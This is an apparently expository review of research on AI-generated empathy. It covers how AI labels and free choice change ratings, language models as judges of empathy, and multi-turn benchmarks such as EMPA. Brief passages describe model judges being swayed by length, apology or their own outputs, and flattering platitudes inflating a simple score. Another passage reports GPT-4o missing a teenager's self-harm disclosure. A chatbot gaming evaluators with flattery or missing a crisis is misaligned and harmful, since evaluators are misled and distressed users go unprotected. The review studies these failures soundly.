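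Raters can sometimes recognise a chatbot's replies even when the source is hidden. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, two of three evaluators identified all 70 of the chatbot's replies, and the third missed one. If raters in other studies were as good at this, their opinions of AI could have affected scores that were meant to be blind. The direction of the error would depend on the rater. Ruben and colleagues' participants marked chatbots down, but a researcher hoping for a striking result might mark them up.

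The 18 participants in Li and colleagues' study asked about their own skin. Before the chat, four were very or extremely concerned about it, and two weeks later only one was. Concern fell no more among those who had talked to a dermatologist than among those who had talked to the supervised model, although with so few people only a very large difference would have shown up. The study also had no group that went without a chat, and because some rashes clear up within two weeks on their own, the chats may not explain the fall.

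## How the AI label and free choice change the result, from 2024

Almost everyone who writes to ChatGPT or Replika knows that a machine will answer, and many of them could write to a person instead. Blind comparisons hide the source of a response from raters. From 2024, several teams measured how knowing the source changes ratings, and which source people pick when they have the choice.

### Separating the words from the source

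A reply labelled "AI" may score lower than one labelled "human" because its wording is worse or because readers dislike the label. Researchers can separate these causes with a crossed design, in which they collect replies from both sources and show each kind under both labels, so half the participants see a false label. The effect of the wording is the difference in scores between the two kinds of text, averaged over the labels, and the *label effect* is the difference between the two labels, averaged over the texts. Researchers also check for an interaction, which would mean that the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other.

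Ruben and colleagues' experiment with the Reddit answers used this design. ChatGPT's wording raised its ratings about three times as much as the AI label lowered them, but the participants were only imagining that they were the patients.

### Replies to people's own troubles

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used the crossed design with recipients. They asked people online to describe aloud a complex situation they were dealing with and to rate how strongly they felt each of six emotions. Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot, replied to 250 of them. Another 233 received a reply from a fellow participant, whom the researchers had asked to make the speaker feel understood. The researchers matched the two kinds of reply for length so that longer replies would not give Bing Chat an advantage.

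The recipients then returned, read their reply under a true or false label, and scored it from 1 to 7. The score for feeling heard combined six items: feeling understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. A Korean statistics course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyses the published data from 455 recipients.

| Measure (1 to 7) | Effect of AI wording | Effect of AI label | Honest AI reply compared with honest human reply |
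|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| Responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The last column is the sum of the other two, which is a fair estimate because there was no significant interaction on any of the four measures. With honest labels, people felt about as heard by Bing Chat as by a human stranger. Wakslak told the University of Southern California's news service that the two effects essentially cancel each other out (USC, 2024).

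The AI label had the least effect on ratings of accuracy, which recipients could check against their own story, and the most on ratings of connection, which requires someone to connect with. Recipients also reported some unease when they learned that a sympathetic reply came from AI, although those who felt positive about AI marked it down less.

The experiment also tested understanding directly by having Bing Chat and the human responders estimate how strongly the speaker felt each of the six emotions. Bing Chat's estimates were closer to the speakers' own ratings. Lahnala and colleagues had recommended comparing an observer's guess with the person's own account in this way. In a follow-up, third-party raters found that Bing Chat gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the humans, who had no training in helping.

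Still, Bing Chat's replies were formulaic. The course page prints ten of them, and eight open with some version of "That sounds like a very difficult situation". Bing Chat told one person, who was torn between repairing a truck and buying a new one, that both options had pros and cons. That person rated the reply only 3.8 out of 7 for feeling heard. Each recipient saw only one reply, so none of them could tire of the repeated opening.

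### How large the penalty is, and what it affects

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, varied only the label on replies written by a language model. Participants shared an emotional experience in a chat window, and some believed that a person had answered. Across nine studies, people rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* gives the total as 6,282 participants and urges caution about applying the result to clinics, since the studies concerned emotional support.

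According to Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, the penalty seemed to come from two of the three parts of empathy, sharing the person's feelings and caring about their welfare. A possible explanation is that people accept that a machine can work out what they feel but doubt that it feels anything or cares what happens to them. The small effect of the label on accuracy in Yin and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation.

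Some of Rubin, Li and colleagues' participants believed that AI had edited a reply labelled human, and the more editing they suspected, the less empathic they found it. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, but this is only a correlation, and a reply that already seemed cold may have aroused the suspicion. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) provide better evidence in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, where they varied the stated author of medical advice. Advice labelled AI scored 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy than advice labelled human, and advice labelled "human + AI" scored 0.26 lower, so naming a human co-author made almost no difference.

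Rubin, Li and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a human. According to Festor and colleagues, people were willing to wait significantly longer for the human. Choosing the human meant giving up an immediate reply, so this is stronger evidence of a preference than a rating is. But it's easier to wait for sympathy over last month's quarrel than for help needed tonight, and someone with a tight chest can't safely wait.

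Third parties seem to care less about the label. Festor and colleagues asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, using 50 pieces by humans and 50 by GPT-4, chosen because earlier judges had found them the most human-sounding. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect, but the researchers had already excluded 288 people who could not correctly recall their instructions. In the second, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page with a small icon. The AI label then lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21.

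Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI was limited, but they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.01. In the second experiment, the label's p-values were 0.04 for cognitive empathy and 0.012 for motivational empathy, both below the more common threshold of 0.05. These results look more like a weak label effect than none. The wording of the advice mattered more than the label. GPT-4's advice scored clearly higher for cognitive and motivational empathy, whatever the label, but had no reliable advantage in emotional empathy.

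In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI label's effect on how heard people felt was 0.49 standard deviations, about twice as large as in either of these studies. People may care more about who is answering when the problem is their own. The studies also used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An AI label can change how people behave as well as how they rate. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions for about 15 minutes. Their partners' answers came from other students or from a language model playing invented students. Participants who believed their partner was an AI wrote about 8% less and felt less close to it afterwards (3.72 compared with 4.17). Those who wrote less also tended to feel less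 close. In a live conversation, a person who holds back gives the chatbot less to respond to, so the label could also make its replies worse.

When its replies were labelled as human, the language model produced more closeness than real students did in the more personal exchanges, apparently because its characters disclosed more about themselves, although these details were invented. Chatbots score lower on Concannon and Tomalin's scale if they make implausible claims about their own experience, but such claims may have been the model's main advantage here.

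### Letting people choose

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whether a human or an AI would answer. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let the participants choose and used only accurate labels.

In the first study, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they described their feelings in three words, then picked a card with a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. Five student research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI replies. Participants rated the reply on seven-point scales, such as how empathetic it was and how comforted it made them feel.

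The second study repeated this with students. The third used replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments instead. The human replies in those experiments came from crisis-line volunteers and members of the public picked for their compassion. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own and chose a source for the reply to each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of the six.

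| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy ratings | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Imagined, painful | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (all items combined) | – |
| 2 | 196 | Imagined, painful | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Imagined, half of them happy | Selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
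| 4 | 148 | Their own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The preference for humans was consistent but mild. Participants in the second study picked the human deck 57.8% of the time, or between 11 and 12 times out of 20 on average. These students behaved as if they all shared the same slight preference, rather than some favouring humans and others AI, and perhaps tried both decks out of curiosity. If every student had picked the human deck with the same 57.8% probability each time, about 69% would have chosen it on most trials, 14% would have split evenly, and 17% would have favoured AI. The actual figures were 69%, 14% and 16%. Participants differed more from one another in the other studies, and about a quarter chose AI most of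 the time in the first and fourth.

AI's lead in the ratings fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.2 when the human replies were better. Wenger and colleagues think the lead probably shrank because of how the human replies were selected. But half of the situations in the third study were happy ones, for which Ovsyannikova and colleagues had found a smaller GPT-4 lead, so the change of situations may explain some of the drop.

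The fourth study suggests another reason. Its human writers were ordinary online participants, not selected for quality, yet the AI's lead was only 0.26. Each of them wrote one reply to one real person. The research assistants in the first two studies had each written 40 replies to people who did not exist, which would wear down most people's sympathy. The size of the AI's lead in such a study depends partly on what the researchers ask the human writers to do.

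Because people chose their source, the ratings are also harder to compare than in a randomised experiment. In the fourth study, the comparison uses ratings from 119 people who received one reply from each source, but each person's two replies were about different experiences. Someone might have told the human about a bereavement and the AI about a missed deadline, which is probably easier to respond to well.

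### What a choice measures

People choose based on what they want before they read the reply and rate it on what they think afterwards, so their choices and ratings can differ without contradiction. For example, you might choose dinner with an old friend over a better meal alone and still admit that the food was worse.

Participants may also have wanted something that the main ratings did not measure. Wenger and colleagues asked separately how connected people felt to the responder and how authentic the reply seemed, and on these questions AI did not reliably beat the better human replies. The researchers asked few questions that could have revealed negative reactions, and they acknowledge that people might also have called the AI's replies disturbing if asked.

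Alternatively, people may have underestimated AI. If so, those who tried both decks should have chosen AI more often as the 20 trials went on and they learned which replies they liked. An average over all the trials can't show whether they did. General experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough to correct the underestimate, since Cameron told Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that frequent users of AI were no more willing to choose it for empathy.

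Wenger and colleagues accept that the preference could reflect a wider aversion to algorithms rather than anything specific to empathy, since people often avoid advice from algorithms on other subjects too. A comparison task, such as choosing whether a person or an AI should explain a tax form, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Who seemed to have made an effort

Wenger and colleagues also asked participants how much effort the responder had put into each reply. Participants knew which replies came from AI, and in all four studies they rated the AI's effort 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the humans' on a five-point scale.

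Perceived effort was closely related to the other ratings. In the second study, each extra point of effort went with one more point of empathy for human replies and about 0.6 more for AI replies. This difference was smaller in the third study, and in the fourth it was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Effort thus seems to matter more when it comes from a person, and human replies that appeared very effortful were rated nearly as empathic as the AI's.

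People who credited a chatbot with effort may really have thought it tried hard, or they may have answered as if a person had written the text. The students in Ruben and colleagues' study had found ChatGPT's replies much less hurried than the physicians', and readers can see such signs of care in a text however much effort went into it. Participants also rated effort and empathy at the same time, so a reply they liked may have scored well on both. The correlation is good evidence that apparent effort and perceived empathy go together, but weaker evidence that one produces the other.

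### Does anyone need to be there?

The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the nine label studies, had already argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that people value empathy partly because it takes the giver time and effort, which a chatbot does not spend. Perry also argued that people who know AI wrote a message lose any sense that someone is sharing their pain or joy.

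According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the bioethicist Jodi Halpern argue that AI empathy in health care is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask whether AI's replies leave people feeling understood and cared for, and decline to debate whether AI can truly empathise (*In praise of empathic AI*, 2024). They point out that human empathy is real, but that people tire of giving it and give more of it to their own group. In the researchers' own trials, ChatGPT did not tire and treated different groups alike, but these were informal tests with a handful of prompts, so they are weak evidence of impartiality. Their larger argument, which doesn't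 depend on these tests, is that if a lonely person feels better after a chat, that relief has some value, whatever produced it.

Experiments can test the parts of this dispute that predict how people will react. Perry was right that the label matters, and that it matters most for connection and the sense of being cared for. But her word "demolishes" overstates the label's effect on feeling heard. Yin and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 5.4 out of 7 for honestly labelled AI replies, close to the 5.5 for honestly labelled human ones. Perry's point about effort was only partly supported. Recipients do respond to apparent effort, but they gave the AI more credit for it than they gave humans, even though the AI makes no effort.

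Ratings cannot test Montemayor and colleagues' moral claim that patients in distress deserve a human being. If true, the claim would still hold even if every patient gave the chatbot the highest rating. Someone who disagrees has to argue that patients are not owed a human being, or that a chatbot is better than no one when patients would otherwise have no one.

Tagesson and Stenseke object to making empathy's value depend on what recipients think of its source. They argue that a parent's empathy is valuable even to a child who doubts it, and that therapy can help people who distrust therapists. They add that attitudes change, citing an experiment in which people who were told that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than people who were told nothing or that it was manipulative. Their first argument implies that recipients' ratings don't show whether empathy is valuable, which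 applies to high ratings as well as low ones.

In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry builds on the idea that empathy takes effort. She proposes that genuine empathy is a sign of how close someone is to you and how committed they will be in future. If a colleague sits with you for an hour after your divorce, you have some evidence that they would help again. In her account, the signal weakens when empathy takes little effort, or is automated or outsourced. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt.

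Perry's account explains why AI involvement might spoil even a message that someone has approved and sent to a friend. Cameron suggested to Penn State that someone too tired to write another condolence message could let AI guide them. On Perry's account, the bereaved friend would have learned from the effort that AI spares the writer, and the results on suspected editing suggest that the friend might mind the AI's help.

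The account fits less well with the strangers in these experiments. Yin and colleagues' responders and the writers in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study were not going to become the recipients' friends, so their empathy predicted almost nothing about the future. Yet people preferred a human label or a human source. They may be applying a habit that is useful with friends to strangers, with whom it has no use. If so, the penalty should be larger when the recipient will see the human again. Researchers could test this by varying whether the two expect to meet.

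Labels also pose a problem for the recipient-first side. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the wording and label effects imply that people felt most heard when AI had written the reply but they believed a human had. Judging replies only by how recipients felt at that moment would therefore favour lying to them. Inzlicht and colleagues reject this because they consider it dishonest and manipulative to offer empathic AI without disclosing that it is AI. They also worry that endlessly patient chatbots could make ordinary friends seem cold by comparison, and that unconditional sympathy could encourage someone to exploit the people close to them. They thus accept that a recipient's feelings at the time are not all that matters.

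People are also rarely asked to choose between a human stranger and an AI stranger. The human stranger received 58% of choices, but that figure is a poor guide to what people would want if they had no human available, or if they had someone close to turn to. Wenger suggested to Penn State that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, which could be tested by comparing a chatbot's reply with no reply. Cameron thought he might accept less skilful empathy from his best friend because it came from someone who knew him.

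## Language models as judges of empathy, and tests over whole conversations, from 2024

Automatic metrics such as BLEU let developers evaluate chatbots without waiting for human raters, but they could rank a cruel reply above a kind one. From about 2024, researchers increasingly used language models as raters instead. A language model can score a long conversation almost as easily as a single reply, so it became practical to test chatbots over ten or more turns.

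### How a model judge works

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, describe a typical prompt for a model judge. It gives guidance on good listening, then three examples scored by experts, and then the conversation to be judged, one question about it and a rating scale. The model must answer with only a number. The researchers set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to keep the scores consistent.

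This procedure does not guarantee that the number measures what the question is meant to measure, so researchers have people score a sample of the same conversations and calculate how well the model agrees with them. If it agrees well enough, they use it to score the rest.

The guidance also contains a view of what good support is. In one example, someone says that they are overwhelmed and that short breaks don't help, and the supporter asks whether they have reached out to a therapist. The guidance criticises this as jumping into "fix it" mode and recommends reflecting the person's frustration and asking what is weighing on them most.

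### Three experts, a crowd and three models

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and scored each conversation with its own dataset's questions. EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME supplied three questions each. Nine more came from a follow-up to Yin and colleagues' experiment on feeling heard, and asked, for example, how much a reply would make the person feel understood. The last six came from Lend an Ear, a new scheme the researchers tried out on people who had four minutes to support a simulated partner with a problem at work.

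Three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the study, answered all 21 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered them too, though Gemini is the only model used in the main results. The researchers took most of the crowd's scores from the original datasets.

The six Lend an Ear questions cover three desirable and three undesirable behaviours, each rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the weighted kappa for each question.

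| How far did the supporter… | Desirable? | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| validate the partner's emotions | Yes | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| ask questions and encourage elaboration | Yes | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| paraphrase to show understanding | Yes | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| give unsolicited advice | No | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| shift the focus to themselves | No | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
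| dismiss the partner's emotions | No | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini. Between the experts and the crowd, the median of the published figures is 0.33, although the article also gives it as 0.20 in one place.

Experts agreed most about acts that a reader can point to in the text. Their kappa was 0.77 for practical advice and 0.76 for EPITOME's explorations, which are questions about the person's experience. It was only 0.29 for EPITOME's interpretations, which require judging whether the reply shows understanding. Gemini tended to be reliable on the same rating questions as the experts.

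The clearest exception is the question about dismissing emotions. The experts agreed moderately well with one another on it, but Gemini hardly agreed with them, and GPT-4o and Claude did no better in supplementary runs. This is a serious weakness in a judge meant to catch harmful replies. Crowdworkers struggled with the question too. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as everybody's. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others counted the reply as validation, encouragement to elaborate or a show of understanding.

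Gemini's 0.60 doesn't mean that it was better than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's, whereas the 0.58 compares individual experts with each other. Gemini had also seen examples scored by experts. Still, it came close to expert reliability on most questions, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The experts may not have been the right standard. For six of the questions, the people who had received the replies had also rated them. The experts' scores barely agreed with the recipients' (median kappa 0.11), and the crowd's agreed somewhat better (0.33). Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd may look closer only because the crowd and the recipients both gave generous scores. But if experts are a poor guide to how a reply made someone feel, a model whose scores closely match theirs is probably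 a poor guide too.

### What agreement can and can't prove

In an invented example of how weighted kappa works, an expert and a model each score 20 replies as 0, 1 or 2 for explorations.

| | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: 0** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expert: 1** | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| **Expert: 2** | 0 | 2 | 3 |

They match on 14 replies and differ by one point on the other six. With squared weights, a one-point difference costs 1 and a two-point difference costs 4, so the total penalty is 6. If the model had given out the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s at random, the expected penalty would be 20. Therefore:

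weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty / penalty expected by chance) = 1 − 6/20 = 0.70

Now suppose they still match on 14 replies, but two of the six disagreements are between a 0 and a 2. If the totals for each score stay the same, the penalty rises to 12 and kappa falls to 0.40, although the percentage of matches hasn't changed.

Kappa is also harder to manipulate than some common alternatives. Many studies of model judges report F1, an accuracy score that treats the experts' answers as correct. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 16 out of 100 on the full seven-point scale, but between 45 and 95 when they reduced the scale to two categories, depending on where they put the cut-off.

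But even a perfect kappa shows only that two raters apply a rule in the same way. Under EPITOME's rule for explorations, the soothing reply to the man with the tight chest scores 2 and the ambulance reply scores 0. If an expert and a model both scored ten replies of each kind by that rule, kappa would be 1. A developer who used the score to choose between chatbots would then pick the one that gives the soothing reply and tells the man to go to bed.

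Lend an Ear could make this worse, because it counts unsolicited advice against the supporter, and the man didn't ask whether he should call an ambulance. The Lend an Ear conversations were all about work, and the rule makes sense for a conversation about a difficult boss, where people often want to be heard before they get a solution. A developer who uses the scheme for a general chatbot needs a separate check for situations where advice is urgent.

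### Judges that favour their own style

The supporter was human in all 200 of Kumar and colleagues' conversations. Developers mostly use model judges to score text written by other models or by the judge itself, which introduces problems that could not have shown up in this comparison.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) summarises several known biases. A judge may change its choice when the same two answers appear in the opposite order, and it may prefer a longer answer that adds no content. The preference for length matters a great deal when judging empathy, since chatbots' replies are often several times as long as people's. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, cite earlier research in which apologetic language flipped judges' preferences about safety by up to 98%. A chatbot that opens every reply with "I'm so sorry" might therefore get a higher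 empathy score partly because of the apology itself.

Judges also tend to score their own replies higher than those of other models, a tendency called *self-preference bias*. It's difficult to measure because a judge's own replies may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's scores for its own replies with an independent "gold" judgement of the same replies. Suppose a judge gives its own replies 8.5 on average and a rival's 7.5. If the gold judgement of the judge's own replies is 8.3, self-preference accounts for only 0.2 points of the 1-point gap. The style of the text and the judge's later training both affect the size of the bias.

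*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias model judges, much as they affect human raters. Researchers can hide the labels, swap the order of the answers and use a judge from a different developer. But judges from different developers may favor the same kinds of answers. Kumar and colleagues' three models agreed with one another about as well as the three experts did, which could reflect accuracy, a common bias or both.

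### Asking the user about every reply

A judge sees only the transcript, but the user also knows what they hoped for and what they left out. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from the users themselves in *SENSE-7*. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with chatbots about things they wanted help with, from writing tasks to distressing situations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2.

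After each conversation, the user went back through it and rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good", both for empathy overall and on seven dimensions:

- understanding the user's feelings
- understanding the user's point of view and goals
- responding appropriately, including knowing when to give advice
- showing concern and a wish to help
- showing interest
- taking the user's circumstances into account
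- remembering and building on earlier exchanges

Conversations with even one poor reply received substantially lower overall ratings. Averaging scores across replies could easily hide such a reply. If nine replies score 5 and one scores 1, the average is still 4.6, but the user may mostly remember the poor one.

Suh and colleagues then gave 672 of the conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to predict the users' ratings on the five-level scale. It was right 48.7% of the time, which the researchers call encouraging, but always answering "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because users gave 314 of the conversations that top rating. GPT-4o's predictions were still related to the users' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but much more weakly than its agreement with experts might suggest.

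Users' comments help explain why. Some users had expectations that they never typed into the chat, so no judge could have seen them. The data also contain few failures to learn from, since only 20 of the 672 conversations averaged "poor" or "very poor". The participants were paid and fairly positive about AI, so other users might give lower ratings.

### The same moves, turn after turn

Ratings of single replies also miss repetition from one turn to the next. To measure it, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, trained a model to label each sentence with any of ten supportive tactics, such as validation, advice, questioning or paraphrasing. They then calculated *stickiness*, the probability that a tactic in one of the supporter's turns appears again in the supporter's next turn.

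Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 322 emotional-support conversations, and 0.27 for the human supporters in 50 Lend an Ear conversations. Advice appeared in 64% to 89% of the models' turns, depending on the model, and was among the tactics they repeated most. Humans and models scored nearly the same on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so that measure did not show the difference in stickiness.

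Length probably explains part of the gap. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used about two of the ten tactics per turn. If they had picked two at random each time, stickiness would have been 0.2. A supporter who wrote longer messages with five tactics picked at random would reach 0.5. But length doesn't explain the whole gap, because a tactic was only slightly more likely to appear if the previous turn had used it for humans, and much more likely for the models.

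In 69 of the SENSE-7 conversations, people were less willing to use the chatbot again when its tactics were stickier (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). This evidence is tentative because it was the only significant result among eight correlations, and one could easily occur by chance.

Zhan and colleagues also trained two small models to vary their tactics. The results for the larger one, Qwen3-4B, show how scoring single replies can mislead. A language model answered the Lend an Ear questions for each turn, and the researchers combined the answers into a score out of 5, reversing the scores for undesirable behaviours.

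| Supporter | Lend an Ear score | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.90 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Trained for quality only | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Trained for quality and variety | 4.67 | 0.42 |

Training for quality alone raised the empathy score by almost a point but made the model more repetitive. Adding a reward for variety reduced the repetition without lowering the score. The trained models never held a real conversation. For each turn, the researchers gave them the original exchange up to that point, including the human supporter's earlier replies, so the study doesn't show how a distressed person would have responded to them.

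### Did GPT-4o's successors lose their empathy?

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Many said newer models felt cold or had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. Each scenario had ten prepared user messages, which stayed the same whatever the chatbot answered. The researchers ran every scenario five times per model, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six dimensions.

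| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models did not differ significantly in empathy (p = 0.115). GPT-5-mini was significantly better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, but significantly worse at avoiding advice that should be left to a professional. A single score for "supportiveness" could have hidden both changes, because one was an improvement and the other a decline.

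Averages over a whole conversation hide more alarming scores at particular moments. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection over the whole conversation, but only 3.6 at the second and third messages, as the teenager was disclosing the self-harm, and some runs scored 0 or 1 there. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. A model that recognises the danger only once the user has spelled it out may respond too late.

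Keeman and Keeman conclude that the complaint about lost empathy was a misdiagnosis, but their data don't fully support this. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The rubric covered attunement and validation but not tone or rhythm, which users may have missed, and a model's warmth can change while its expressed empathy stays the same. GPT-5-mini was also the smallest model of its generation, so the comparison doesn't show how the larger models behaved.

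The judge is another weakness, because it belongs to the first author's company and nobody had checked its scores against human experts. The crisis detection finding is more convincing than the one on empathy because the differences were much larger, but it needs the same check.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users loved GPT-4o because it was erratic, and that users remembered its best moments and not its failures, but the study did not test this. The empathy scores offer little support for the idea, since o4-mini's scores varied even more and users showed it no such devotion. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users ever talked to o4-mini.

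### EMPA and the direction of a conversation

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in conversation with a simulated user, played by a language model, because prepared messages can't show whether a chatbot wins over someone who resists help. The simulated user has a fixed personality, a history and particular needs, reacts to each reply, and may refuse to open up at first. A model judge records whether each exchange brought progress or setbacks, and must quote evidence. Another model, the "director", can reveal more of the user's memories or end the conversation.

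EMPA tracks three needs: to be understood, to be comforted, and to be helped to act. It treats them as three directions in space. A reply earns credit according to how far it moves the user in the direction of their needs:

credit = size of the reply's effect × cos(angle between the effect and the need)

To illustrate EMPA's calculation with invented numbers, suppose a user needs 3 units of understanding, 4 of comfort and no push to act.

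| Reply | Understanding | Comfort | Push to act | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user | 0 | +2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Urges a plan | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Urges a plan and brushes the feelings aside | 0 | −1 | +3 | −0.8 |

After the comforting reply, the user needs only 2 more units of comfort but still needs 3 of understanding. Offering the same amount of comfort again would earn about 1.1, so a chatbot that keeps soothing gets less and less credit for it. This is a good way to discourage the repetition that Zhan and colleagues found, but it depends on the scenario listing the right needs. If the scenario about the man with the tight chest had left out a push to act, telling him to call an ambulance would earn nothing.

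Zhang and colleagues selected 30 scenarios from more than 1,000. Twenty-six of the 30 were hard or extreme, and half had a defensive user. They report testing 14 models, but their leaderboard lists 16. The overall score combines the conversation's outcome, efficiency and stability, and it can exceed 100.

| Model | Relief by the end | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 99.5 | 107.2 |
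| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.9 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 14.3 |

GPT-4o, the model that #keep4o users wanted back, comes near the bottom of the table, although it scored 8.73 out of 10 for empathy in Keeman and Keeman's test. The two tests use different scenarios and judges, so their scores can't be compared directly. But a model could plausibly write sympathetic replies to prepared messages and still make no progress with someone who pushes back. Several models in the middle of the table kept offering validation, which brought relief only after many turns.

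To test whether flattery could inflate the scores, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with gushing platitudes, generic motivational slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell in 82% of cases, by 4.4 points on average, while a simpler score rose by 1.7 points on average. They describe the simpler score in one place as a model judge without a rubric and in another as the size of a reply's effect without its direction, so it's unclear which of the two rose. In a second test, they kept 251 replies unchanged but altered what the user needed. EMPA's score fell in 73% of cases, so it doesn't depend only on kind wording.

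These tests show that EMPA responds to the needs in its scenarios, which most empathy scores can't do. But real people may not feel relief at the replies that improve the simulated user's state. The human review was only a small pilot, and a language model playing a distressed person may respond favorably to the kind of reply that language models write.

### How much room the tests have left

Developers would learn very little from further gains on tests that score one reply at a time, because models already score close to the maximum. Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards, reached 4.67 out of 5 on Lend an Ear after training, far above the human supporters. In Keeman and Keeman's test, even the oldest model scored near the top of the empathy scale.

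EMPA was designed to be harder, but the best models in early 2026 already scored near the top of its relief measure. Newer models have since replaced them. The test may still separate models by how efficiently they help, or with harder scenarios.

Chatbots have much more room to improve in simulated companionship over months. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSide*, invented 2,000 people and gave each a history of two to three years, with an average of 57 chat sessions. A chatbot has to notice from this history when the person is close to breaking down, and then offer support that suits them. The judge can see the person's thoughts, which are hidden from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score for emotional companionship, at 36.6%. However, Wu and colleagues tested only the smaller, cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the result doesn't show what those companies'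 strongest models can do.

GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83 out of 10 for empathy in Keeman and Keeman's test but scored 2 out of 5 here. It recognised that the person needed emotional support in 42% of cases. Connecting it to external memory systems improved its recall of the causes of someone's distress by 14% to 27%, but lowered its scores for helping them manage their emotions by 36% to 44%. Wu and colleagues think the memory systems return isolated facts without the order and context that gave them meaning.

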